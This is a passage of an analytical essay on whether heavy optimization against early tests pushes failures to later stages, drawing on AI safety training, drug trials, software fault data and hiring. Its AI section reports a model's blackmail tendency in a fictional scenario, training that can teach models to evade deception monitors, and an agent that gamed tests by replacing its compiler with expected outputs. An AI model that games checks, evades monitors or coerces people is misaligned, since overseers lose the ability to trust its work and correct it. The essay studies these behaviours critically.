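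This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory about combining tests, but other design features probably helped too. The agents saw scores but no test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data. The researchers also discarded methods that clearly damaged general ability, so the agents couldn't make a model safe by making it useless. Developers who train directly on cases like those in the test have fewer of these protections.

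The size of the visible gains is less certain than their direction. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from lucky measurements, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing scores. The held-out benchmark and Petri avoid much of this bias. In a larger experiment, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents optimized against Petri, so its scores, which also improved, were no longer independent evidence.

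### Why safe behaviour may be harder to carry over

Safety may be harder to generalize broadly than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate a teacher that does the same tasks but ignores safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks in every setting tested.

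The proposed explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in complicated ways. Deleting files, for instance, may be the purpose of one job and disastrous in another. A model can therefore learn to do a new job before it learns which precautions the job needs. If so, adding more examples from the same few tasks may not be enough, and a safety test built from those tasks will overstate how safely the model behaves elsewhere. The comparison with an unsafe teacher separates this problem from the general difficulty of learning new tasks. However, the comparison does not involve deliberate optimization against a test, so it explains why narrow training can fail but does not show that such training makes late failures more common.

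Another remedy, removing bad examples from the training data, also works less well than one might expect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers, without later reinforcement learning. It had some unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to commit blackmail in the fictional dilemma. These traits came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the questions from the training data did not.

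Khalifa and colleagues had more success with this remedy in their arithmetic game, where cheating is easy to define and check. A tendency toward blackmail may instead come from many examples that each look harmless, and a filter that checks examples one at a time would pass them all. Engels and Nanda could not identify exactly which features of the data carried the traits. Their blackmail scenario is also highly contrived, as they acknowledge, so it is better evidence of how traits spread through training than of how often a released model would blackmail anyone.

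Developers can also train a model against a monitor that looks for deception or other misbehaviour. Depending on how they do this, the model may become more honest or only better at evading the monitor.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful account of alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside a company that trains such models, and it lacks the controlled comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found their best training data by trying many versions and checking how far the benefits extended. The more obvious approach,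 training on cases like the test, had failed that check.

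## Historical records: drug development

The experiments on code and AI models could change one thing at a time, but most of their late stages were stand-ins for real use. In the late stages of drug development, real patients take the drug, and the records go back to the 1960s. But companies don't put similar drugs through weaker and stronger early tests to compare what happens later, so the records show changes in late failure much better than they show the causes.

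### From the laboratory to approval

Preclinical testing, in cells and then in animals, checks whether a candidate drug has the intended effect, whether it is toxic, and how the body absorbs and clears it (its *pharmacokinetics*). Phase I trials give the drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety and pharmacokinetics. Phase II trials test whether the drug helps patients. Phase III trials test the benefit again in much larger groups and check for rarer harms. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug.

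The table combines the average costs from Sertkaya and colleagues with pass rates that CMR International, an industry research body, published in 2014. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports these pass rates.

| Stage | Average cost | Pass rate | Left from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical safety tests | $11.8 million | 66% | 660 |
| Phase I | $7.1 million | 44% | 290 |
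| Phase II | $21.0 million | 26% | 76 |
| Phase III | $89.3 million | 72% | 54 |
| Regulatory review | – | 91% | 49 |

Phase II is the hardest stage to pass, because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works in patients. On these figures, a drug that fails in Phase III has cost about three times as much by then as one that fails in Phase II. But ten times as many drugs fail in Phase II as in Phase III, so Phase II failures cost more in total.

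Other datasets give different rates. The same article cites an estimate by Paul and colleagues that 12.8% of drugs get through all three phases, compared with 8% in the table. The rate also depends on what counts as one candidate. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* describes an earlier study that counted a drug once for each disease it might treat and found much higher success rates than other studies of about the same years. A trend that combines several sources can therefore reflect a change in counting rules rather than in the drugs.

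### Fewer failures from poor pharmacokinetics

The best-known evidence that drug failures have moved comes from a 2004 article by Ismail Kola of Merck and John Landis of Schering-Plough. According to the summary in *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), poor pharmacokinetics accounted for about 40% of failures in 1991 and less than 10% in 2000. A drug has poor pharmacokinetics if, for example, too little of it reaches the blood or the body clears it too quickly. The share probably fell because companies learned to look for such problems before human trials. Scannell and colleagues mention one result, Lipinski's "rule of five", which uses a few chemical properties to predict whether the body will absorb a small molecule taken by mouth.

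A chart from Japan's health ministry (MHLW), *開発候補化合物の開発中止理由* (2009), compares the same two years. Pharmacokinetics was the main reason for stopping development in 1991, and safety had become a more common reason by 2000. The chart is adapted from a 2003 article and may use the same data, so it adds little independent support.

*Clinical sea change*, in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, gives figures that suggest a smaller fall. It reports that around 2003, 80% of new drugs failed in human trials, including 30% that failed in Phase I, mostly because of their pharmacokinetics or pharmacodynamics (their effects on the body). If "mostly" means at least half of the Phase I failures, these causes explain at least 15 of every 80 failures, or 19%. The fall may look smaller because these figures include pharmacodynamics.

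Even if the fall was as large as Kola and Landis found, it concerns why drugs failed, not the stage at which they failed. When one cause's share of failures falls, the combined share of the others must rise, whether or not the drugs have improved. As an invented example, suppose 100 drugs enter human trials and 90 fail, 36 of them because of poor pharmacokinetics. Of the other 64 drugs, 10 succeed. Companies then fix pharmacokinetic problems until they cause only a tenth of failures. The fixed drugs may prove effective and safe as often as the other 64, or they may all fail for other reasons.

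| | Before | Fixed drugs do as well as others | Fixed drugs all fail anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacokinetic failures | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Other failures | 54 | 77 | 81 |
| Successes | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Late failure rate | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Other failures per success | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

Failures from other causes rise from 54 to 77 if the fixed drugs are as good as the others, and to 81 if they all fail. An increase in failures from poor effectiveness therefore doesn't show that the work on pharmacokinetics was wasted. The number of failures from other causes per success is more useful, because it stays at 5.4 in the first case and rises to 8.1 in the second. This matters for cost because Phase I can reveal poor pharmacokinetics, whereas a lack of effectiveness usually appears in Phase II or III.

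The late failure rates in the two cases differ by only 4 percentage points. Most of the fixed drugs fail in either case, because most drugs have something else wrong with them. Historical records would have to be quite precise to distinguish real progress from no progress.

### The dispute over redistribution

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, July 2026) collects 60 estimates of the failure rate in human trials from 25 publications. NAMs are "new approach methodologies", such as human cell models and computer simulations, that could replace animal tests. The table gives the average failure rate for each decade, with the failures per success that it implies and the share of failures that companies attribute to biological reasons, meaning effectiveness, safety or pharmacokinetics.

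| Decade | Failure rate in human trials | Failures per success | Biological share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 89.7% | 8.7 | 81% |
| 1970s | 80.8% | 4.2 | 71% |
| 1980s | 79.5% | 3.9 | 73% |
| 1990s | 88.1% | 7.4 | 74% |
| 2000s | 90.7% | 9.8 | 80% |
| 2010s | 90.8% | 9.9 | 84% |

Biological reasons accounted for about 77% of failures on average across 36 sets of reported reasons. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Filipova and colleagues conclude that current preclinical testing, which relies heavily on animals, does not predict human results well enough.

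Groenen objected in a letter to the journal. According to the reply in *Six decades of evidence*, Groenen interprets Kola and Landis's findings as showing that failures were redistributed, not reduced. Filipova and colleagues answer that Kola and Landis suggested redistribution as a possibility but did not demonstrate it, and that the findings cannot settle whether better predictive methods would reduce failures.

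The reply is right about what Kola and Landis showed, since a breakdown by cause is consistent with both columns of the invented example. But the 77% figure is also inconclusive, because pharmacokinetics and effectiveness are both included in it as biological reasons, and a shift from one to the other would leave it unchanged.

The synthesis leaves out drugs that failed before human trials, so it can't be used to calculate the share of failures that happened late. Better pharmacokinetic screening could have lowered that share if companies rejected more compounds early, or raised it if chemists altered compounds until they passed.

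The late failure rate and the number of late failures per success both rose, at least from the 1980s to the 2000s. Failures per success went from 3.9 to 9.8 while companies largely solved one of their main problems. This rise is consistent with redistribution if something else was also making trials harder to pass, since redistribution alone would not have changed the rate. However, the rate was almost as high in the 1960s, before most modern screening methods existed.

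The quality of the data is another reason for caution. The averages give a study of 58 drugs the same weight as one of 21,143. The early figures come mostly from surveys of companies and the later ones from large commercial databases. Even for nearly the same years, the choice of database matters a lot. GEN (2009) reports that Kola and Landis found that 11% of drugs that entered human trials were approved, so 89% failed. Another analysis, which used a different database and the ten largest US companies by sales, found a failure rate of 81%. This 8-point difference is twice the gap between the two outcomes in the invented example.

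The standard for success also rose. *Managing risks in drug discovery* points out that a new drug often has to compete with good existing treatments. Regulators became more cautious about safety, and in 2008 the FDA asked for long-term heart safety trials of new diabetes drugs. Higher standards can raise the late failure rate by themselves.

Groenen makes the related argument that failure rates reflect an "economic equilibrium" shaped by rising standards, harder biology and a policy of stopping doubtful projects quickly. Filipova and colleagues respond that most reported failures are biological and that Groenen's sources do not measure how much each factor contributes. Their second point is fair, but the first is weaker, because a company that takes on a harder disease for commercial reasons will still record the cause of failure as lack of effectiveness. *The 5% Problem*, a review of research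 on animal testing, distinguishes failures for lack of money, which are not evidence about the animal tests, from failures because a drug proved ineffective or toxic in people, which contradict an earlier animal result.

Many of the researchers on Filipova's side work for organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing. They disclosed this, registered their methods in advance and had two people extract the data independently. These precautions reduce the risk of bias in the numbers more than in the interpretation.

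### Did the same problems return under another name?

A drug can have acceptable levels in the blood and still not reach the organ it is meant to treat, or not act strongly enough on its target. It will then fail in Phase II, and the company will probably record the cause as lack of effectiveness. If this happens often, some of the fall in pharmacokinetic failures comes only from recording them under a different cause.

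*Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues, 2012) gives some support to this suspicion. It reviews Phase II decisions on 44 Pfizer programmes. Most failures came from a lack of effectiveness, but in 43% of cases the company couldn't tell whether it had adequately tested the biological idea behind the drug. Some of those drugs may have failed because too little reached the target, and others because the idea was wrong. The review covers only one company and does not show how common such cases were before 1991.

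Lack of effectiveness was still the main cause of failure in later records. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* summarizes a count of 218 failures between Phase II and submission to regulators from 2013 to 2015. Of the 174 with a stated reason, 52% failed on effectiveness and 24% on safety, compared with 56% and 28% in 2011–2012. Figures for these later stages include few pharmacokinetic failures because Phase I should already have caught them.

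*The endless frontier?* studied drug projects in the United States, Europe and Japan. It found lower failure rates in preclinical research and in every clinical phase for stages that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in 2000–2009, though the fall in Phase III was not statistically significant. Clinical failure was still more common than in the 1990s. These trends don't fit the idea that companies have simply become better at getting bad drugs past early tests, because that should have raised the clinical failure rate. The study counts a project as successful if it moves to the next stage within four years, so faster decisions could account for part of the improvement.

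### AstraZeneca's reform

AstraZeneca's drugs from 2005 to 2010 often failed in late trials. In 2011 the company reorganized its research around five questions: whether a project had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of nominated candidates that successfully completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

These figures combine early and late failures. A success rate of 4% means 24 failures per success, and a rate of 19% means about 4.3. Late failures per success must therefore have fallen unless fewer than 18% of the failures in the earlier period were late, which is unlikely given the company's history of failing in late trials.

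A return to average probably explains little of AstraZeneca's improvement. Companies tend to reorganize after unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely without any reform. But multiplying the CMR pass rates from preclinical testing through Phase III gives an industry average of 5.4%, so returning to it would have raised AstraZeneca's rate by only one or two percentage points.

It is much harder to say which part of the reform worked. Filipova and colleagues list simultaneous changes to target selection, pharmacokinetic modelling, biological markers, patient selection and safety assessment, along with new human cell models. Everyone who reported the improvement was also an employee and shareholder of the company. And 2012–2016 is short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug, so many of the drugs that completed Phase III in those years must have entered development before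 2011. The 19% therefore can't come from a single group of drugs that the new system picked and followed to the end.

One suspected cause of the earlier failures is that companies rewarded research teams for the number of drugs they advanced. A team rewarded this way gains by passing a doubtful drug to the next stage, where somebody else discovers the problem years later. AstraZeneca's reform tried to build a culture of "truth seeking", which suggests its managers saw this problem. Scannell and colleagues also cite an argument by Ringel and others that US drug approvals have risen since 2010 partly because managers put more weight on learning the truth about a drug than on moving it forward.

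This makes quotas a plausible cause, but the comparison before and after 2011 can't separate their effect from that of better biology. According to Filipova and colleagues, safety problems accounted for more than half of the projects the company ended in its original review. Teams under pressure might overlook warning signs, but weak safety tests would produce the same failures without pressure.

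The number of drugs in early trials also grew across the industry. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that in the decade to 2003, the number in Phase I rose by 85% to nearly 750 and the number in Phase II rose by 90% to nearly 1,250, while the number in Phase III stayed at about 400. If companies were adding weaker drugs, Phase II seems to have stopped the extra ones before they reached Phase III, where trials are most expensive. But these figures count the drugs in trials at one time, so longer Phase II trials would also have raised the Phase II count.

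### Drugs discovered with AI

More recently, AI-discovered drugs have done better than earlier drugs in the first phase of human trials, but not clearly better in the second. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80% to 90% passed Phase I, well above the historical average. About 40% passed Phase II, which they considered close to the historical rate.

Phase I mostly checks safety and pharmacokinetics, which chemists can partly predict from a molecule's structure. Phase II depends more on whether the biological hypothesis behind the drug is right. AI tools that are good at designing safe molecules with suitable pharmacokinetics could therefore raise the Phase I pass rate without changing the Phase II rate.

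To see the effect on the three measures, suppose that 85% of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase I, compared with 44% of other drugs (the CMR figure), and that 40% of each group pass Phase II.

| Per 100 drugs | Other drugs | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in Phase I | 56 | 15 |
| Fail in Phase II | 26 | 51 |
| Pass both | 18 | 34 |
| Late share (Phase II) | 32% | 77% |
| Late failure rate | 60% | 60% |
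| Late failures per success | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The late share more than doubles and the number of Phase II failures nearly doubles, but the number of drugs that pass both phases also nearly doubles. If better design had only helped bad drugs get through Phase I, the Phase II pass rate would have fallen to about 21%, because the same 18 drugs would have passed out of 85. The unchanged Phase II rate is therefore a good result, because it means the additional drugs reaching Phase II are as sound as the usual ones.

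The evidence for an unchanged rate is weak, though. If 4 of 10 drugs pass, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, a range that includes both a large improvement and the 21% expected from disguise alone. The conclusion also depends on the baseline, since 40% would be a clear improvement on CMR's 26%. Companies may also have tried AI first on diseases they already understood well, which would make the method look better than it is. And because trials take years, the drugs in these results were designed with much older tools than today's.

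### Searching hard with a poor test

Antibacterial research is a clearer example of companies using a screen intensively to little effect. In the early 1930s, the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice. One dye protected the mice although it did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body converted it into its active form. A cheaper screen that used only bacteria in a dish would have rejected it. Refining this dye led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug.

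By 1995 companies were instead identifying genes that bacteria need to survive, isolating the proteins those genes make, and testing huge collections of chemicals against each protein. Scannell and colleagues write that GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such searches with up to 500,000 compounds each. These produced 16 hits and 5 leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Across 34 companies, more than 125 searches against 60 proteins yielded no credible candidate.

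A chemical can block an isolated protein and still be useless against an infection, because bacteria have barriers that keep many chemicals out and pumps that remove others. Some genes that bacteria need in the laboratory may also matter less inside a patient. Domagk tested compounds in infected mice, which checked for all of these problems at once. In the normal model, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a predictive validity of 0.8 is expected to be 2.2 standard deviations above average in quality. The best of 10 million on a test with a validity of 0.2 is expected to be only about 1.1 above. These validities are illustrative, since nobody measured the real ones.

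The newer searches may have done worse for other reasons. They were looking for drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their chemical collections contained few suitable compounds. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk also had a limited range of compounds to choose from, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with methods like his. Researchers have since returned to screening live bacteria, now much faster.

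The candidates from the protein searches failed in later laboratory tests, before any human trial. The case supports the claim that selecting hard on a poor test can waste a great deal of effort, but it isn't an example of failures moving into expensive clinical trials.

By 2007, at least 883 candidate stroke treatments had shown some benefit in animals, according to a review that Scannell and colleagues quote. Researchers had tested 97 of these in later trials in patients, and only two had clear evidence of working. The animal studies often used conditions that made success easier. In 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers gave it a median of 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the failed human trials received it after a median of 5 hours. Some of the animal experiments also used anaesthetics that themselves appear to protect the brain.

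This is closer to the original worry, because a drug can look good in such a test without being any better for patients. But researchers may not have chosen the conditions to get a pass, since a laboratory animal is easier to treat promptly than a person who has to reach a hospital. Tirilazad might work in people who receive it within minutes, in which case the animal test was accurate but had little practical use.

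The choice of screen can shape which cancer drugs get through. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute tested compounds on two fast-growing mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it switched to 60 human cancer cell lines. Companies and academic researchers also relied on fast-growing cells. The resulting drugs worked well against some rare, fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Scannell and colleagues point out that researchers had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate affects its response to these drugs. Companies kept using screens based on fast-growing cells well beyond the small group of cancers they suited.

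Animal safety tests have moderate predictive power. One industry analysis, which Filipova and colleagues cite, gives them a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84% for toxicity in people. If companies rejected every drug these tests flagged, they would keep 84% of the safe drugs and 52% of the toxic ones, raising the odds that a remaining drug is safe by a factor of about 1.6. But the analysis includes only drugs that went on to human trials, so range restriction probably makes the tests look weaker than they are.

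### Why good screens go out of use

Scannell and Bosley proposed that failure rates could have risen without anyone optimizing too hard against a test, because companies stop using good laboratory models of disease and keep using poor ones. A good model helps companies find good drugs. Those drugs eventually become cheap generics, which leaves little profit in developing new ones, so companies stop working on the disease. A poor model finds few good drugs, so the disease remains a problem and companies may go on using the same model for decades.

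They cite animal studies of stomach acid, which led to two successful classes of ulcer drug, as an example of a good model and cancer cell lines as an example of a poor one. If they are right, the average predictive validity of the screens in use can fall even if no individual screen gets worse.

The overall failure rate could rise a lot when companies abandon diseases that already have good, cheap drugs. Suppose half of all drug projects target a disease with a good model and succeed 30% of the time, while the other half target a disease with a poor model and succeed 5% of the time. If companies abandon the first disease, the overall failure rate rises from 82.5% to 95%. That is about the size of the rise between the 1980s and the 2000s in *Need for NAMs*, although the numbers in this example are invented.

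Success rates vary widely between diseases. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis by Shih and others of about 10,000 drugs for 1,400 conditions, in which some combinations of condition and drug type, including one class of ulcer drugs, always succeeded and others always failed. This fits the explanation, but differences between diseases at one time do not show that companies abandoned the good models and so raised the average failure rate. Some diseases may also just be easier to treat.

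Optimizing compounds against an early screen can produce drugs that work in patients if the screen is good, as happened with hepatitis C. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. Ten years later, researchers built a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copied itself reliably in laboratory cells. Companies used it to screen and improve compounds in large numbers, and the resulting drugs cure most patients. The drugs worked in people despite this heavy optimization because the test captured the part of the virus's life cycle that they had to stop.

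Failure rates within a single disease can help distinguish the retirement of good models from over-optimization. If good models are going out of use, projects that use the same model for the same disease should fail about as often as before, and the overall failure rate should rise because the mix of diseases changes. If companies are over-optimizing against their screens, failure should become more common within the same disease as they search more intensively with the same model. The averages that Groenen and Filipova dispute combine all diseases, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

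## Project records: software defects before and after release

Industry-wide failure rates for drugs average over many diseases and companies. Software records can be much more detailed, because many teams log each fault along with the stage at which they found it and the part of the program that contained it. Researchers can use these logs to check whether the parts that failed most in testing also failed most after release.

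### Faults in testing and faults in use

*Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) compares faults found before and after release in two successive releases of a large telephone switching system. The system's code is divided into modules, most of them between 1,000 and 3,000 lines long. Fenton and Ohlsson took a random sample of new or changed modules from each release. The first sample had 140 modules with 1,669 faults in total, and the second had 246 modules with 3,646 faults. They counted faults from function and system tests as pre-release, and faults from site tests and the first year of operation as post-release. Site tests take place once the system is part of a network.

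Faults clustered in a few modules both before and after release, but these were mostly different modules. Many engineers had expected the same few badly built modules to cause most of the trouble at every stage. A fifth of the modules contained about 60% of the pre-release faults, and a tenth contained all of the post-release faults in the first release and 80% in the second. Modules with no faults after release had contained 93% of the pre-release faults in the first release and 77% in the second. Fenton and Ohlsson concluded that the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, and that those with the most faults after release were among those with the fewest before.

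The 93% figure is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. At least nine tenths of the modules in that release had no faults after release, so they would have held roughly 90% of the earlier faults even if the two counts were unrelated. The figure is much better evidence against the idea that the same modules stay bad. The modules with faults after release, at most a tenth of the total, had held only 7% of the earlier faults, whereas the worst tenth in testing must have held at least 30%.

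Two later studies of telecommunications software found the opposite pattern. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) covered three projects, and *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) covered five successive releases of Ericsson mobile switching software. In all five releases, modules with more faults before release also had more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88. The 2013 paper also cites correlations above 0.9 for Eclipse, an open-source programming tool.

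However, the second replication had no data from operation, so its own post-release faults came only from site tests. Site tests may miss the same faults as earlier tests do. In Fenton and Ohlsson's first release, about three quarters of the post-release faults came from real use. The replication is therefore good evidence that faults persist from one test to the next, but weaker evidence about what customers experience.

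These five releases also show that the share of faults found late can be misleading. Site tests found 38% of all recorded faults in one release, or 0.65 per thousand lines of code, and 19% in another, or 0.83 per thousand lines. The second release had a lower share despite having more late faults per line, because its earlier tests had found over three times as many faults per line as the first release's.

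### Why the counts can reverse

*New Directions*, a 1999 account of the switching-system research, suggests that modules with few faults in testing may simply not have had much testing. Suppose a module contains *N* faults, tests find a fraction *t* of them, and use reveals a fraction *u* of the rest. If developers fix everything they find and add no new faults, then

faults before release = *N* × *t*

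faults after release = *N* × (1 − *t*) × *u*

The following modules are invented.

| Module | Faults (*N*) | Found by tests (*t*) | Revealed by use (*u*) | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90% | 50% | 18 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 20% | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 80% | 50% | 40 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 80% | 50% | 8 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 80% | 10% | 40 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 | 2 |

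A and B differ only in how well their tests work, so the one with better tests has more defects found before release and fewer after. C and D differ only in how many faults they started with. C started with more, so it has more defects found at both stages. E started with more faults than F, but customers rarely use it, so it has more defects found before release and fewer after. The studies may disagree because the factor that varied most, whether test quality, initial faults or customer use, differed among the systems they examined.

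There is some evidence for uneven testing as an explanation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project, studied by Wu and others, in which the 38% of modules that had seemed least fault-prone in testing produced 94% of the faults in the field. The pattern did not recur in the same developers' next project, and Wu and others attributed the difference to how much review and testing each project had received. Fenton and Ohlsson had no record of testing effort, so they couldn't check this explanation in their data. *New Directions* instead describes a probability model built partly from expert judgement. In the model, given a complex design and inaccurate testing, there is a 75% chance of few faults per line in testing and a 63% chance of many after release. This result shows that the explanation is coherent but doesn't confirm it.

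Uneven use probably matters a lot too. Hatton summarizes a study by Ed Adams at IBM in which about 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures. A module with dozens of rarely triggered faults could fail less often than a heavily used module with a single fault.

Tests may also be unable to trigger some faults, regardless of effort. Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared 7,128 defects that escaped into released open-source software with the same number that developers caught earlier in the same projects. Earlier research they review found that escaped defects often need unusual workloads, configurations or runtime conditions. In their own data, escaped defects occurred mostly in older code that developers had changed often. The code's history distinguished these defects from those caught earlier better than its structure did.

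The method automatically sorted defects into those caught before release and those released, partly by the wording of bug reports. It treated "steps to reproduce" as a sign that a defect had been released and mention of an automated test as a sign that it had been caught earlier. Human reviewers disagreed with only 12 of 400 classifications, but they relied largely on the same reports, so they could have made the same mistakes where the wording was misleading.

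None of these explanations requires anyone to have optimized against the tests. In every row of the table, developers fix the faults that the tests find. Disguising those faults would weaken the reversal. If the developers of module A had only hidden its 18 visible faults from the tests, customers would have encountered about 10 faults instead of 1. When a module fails often in testing and rarely in heavy use, that is therefore a sign that its developers repaired the faults. Fenton and Ohlsson's result, if it holds, is slight evidence against the worry that fixing code until it passes only postpones its failures.

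### The pesticide paradox

Beizer (1990) states in *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He calls this the "pesticide paradox", by analogy with a pesticide that kills vulnerable insects and leaves resistant ones.

Suppose a program has 100 faults and its tests can reveal 80 of them. Once the team fixes all 80 properly, running the same tests again will find nothing unless someone changes the code. Any further failure has to come after release from the other 20 faults, so customers face 20 faults instead of 100.

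Gaming the tests would also make them all pass, but the 80 faults would remain in a form the tests didn't catch, as with the *SpecBench* agent that replaced its compiler with a table of expected outputs. Held-out tests of the same kind would reveal those 80 faults. Finding the other 20 takes a different kind of test, such as running the program under heavy load.

Beizer doubts that software simply gets better as teams remove the easier bugs, because programs also grow more complex. The added complexity could introduce new faults even if every repair works.

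The paradox can also make late failures look more expensive. If the easy faults are fixed before release, the average fault found afterward will be harder to diagnose, even though the same hard faults were there from the start. Comparing average repair costs before and after release would then make the difficulty of the faults look like an effect of finding them late.

### The history of a cost curve

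Most claims that software defects cost more to fix later rest on *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm, who had already written about the effect in 1976. The book's cost curve combined figures from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For large projects, it showed the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. Boehm also published data on small projects that suggested a flatter curve, but later writers often left these data out.

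Menzies and colleagues found that the underlying data points were unavailable, and that some of the original reports did not make clear whether "cost" meant working time or money. They also checked a later paper that cited nine sources for the rising cost. Only Boehm's book used actual project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. A 1995 Nortel report described exponentially higher costs for patches in the field than for fixes in system testing. But design changes to a million-line missile defence system took only about twice the effort of later kinds of change, and NASA's Johnson Space Center found that some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

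Menzies and colleagues found just one statistically significant increase in resolution time in their own 171 projects. Mistakes made during planning took a median of 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately. This is far from a hundredfold rise, but the data were noisy enough that smaller increases could have gone undetected. The slowest tenth of requirements mistakes took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 in system testing, which is also a threefold difference but was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence against the famous curve as a general law, but much weaker evidence that delay adds no time.

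The projects were also fairly small. Half had teams of six or fewer, half lasted 61 days or less, and half of those with a recorded size added or changed no more than about 4,200 lines. Menzies and colleagues say they have no evidence either way about high-assurance software, systems with complex architecture or teams with poor engineering discipline. Their sample included some aviation and medical-device projects, but too few to analyse separately. The study also did not account for defect severity, so a few severe defects could matter more than the medians suggest.

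How easily a team can update its software probably matters as much as its size. Menzies and colleagues note that Facebook could release a new version of its whole program in 30 minutes each day. The maker of a medical implant or a satellite may have to repeat safety checks or find a way to reach the device, so even a ten-minute correction to the code can be expensive. Sometimes the maker can't update the device at all.

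Cotroneo and colleagues found that in C and C++ projects, defects that reached users took longer to fix and needed more complex changes than defects caught earlier. In Java projects the effort was more uniform. This is better evidence about released software than the data of Menzies and colleagues, which stop at delivery. But the study compares different defects, so it can't separate the effect of delay from the pesticide paradox, in which the defects that survive testing are the subtler ones. Repair effort also leaves out the harm a defect does before anyone fixes it.

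### AI-assisted development

Good field data on whether AI-assisted development causes more failures after release are still scarce. Cotroneo and colleagues cite a forecast by industry analysts that, by 2027, a quarter of the defects reaching users will result from too little human oversight of AI-written code. The METR study had maintainers review AI-written patches but did not track any of the patches after release.

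*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with projects that did not. Adoption was associated with a 1.84-fold increase in lines of code added. Code in projects that adopted Cursor was 9% more complex than code in other projects with similar growth and activity. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely mistakes without running the program, rose as projects grew, but adoption had no significant separate effect on them.

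These are early measures of code quality, not late failures, and a rise in complexity may be a poor guide to what happens in use. Fenton and Ohlsson found no evidence that popular complexity measures were good predictors of which modules would fail. The larger volume of code may matter more, since Cotroneo and colleagues found escaped defects concentrated in code that developers changed often. If AI tools lead to more frequent changes in old code, more defects might escape even if each change is as good as before, though neither study tested this.

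*Speed at the Cost of Quality* also estimates that complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the gain in speed. The 9% increase is much smaller, though growth in the codebase also adds complexity.

The evidence from both studies is correlational. Teams choose whether to adopt Cursor, and those about to attempt something more ambitious may be more likely to adopt it. The statistical controls account for past growth and activity, but not fully for a team's plans. A direct test would track post-release failures in similar projects before and after adoption, and record how often people or agents revised the code to make it pass.

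## Field studies: hiring

Unlike drugs and software, job applicants know they are being screened and can change how they present themselves. Employers usually start with a written application, may add a questionnaire or test, and then interview the applicants who remain. The late stage is the job itself. A bad hire often goes unnoticed for months, because applications and interviews mostly show how people describe their work, and new employees need time to learn the job before anyone can judge them fairly. Even then, supervisors' ratings are noisy. Hiring researchers commonly assume that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

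### How well selection methods predict performance

For over two decades, the standard estimates of predictive validity in hiring came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of them were too high. The table gives old and revised estimates for some common methods, as listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column uses the normal model from earlier to estimate the share of hires who would perform below the average applicant if an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on that method alone. With no screen, the share would be 50%.

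| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Below-average hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 23% |
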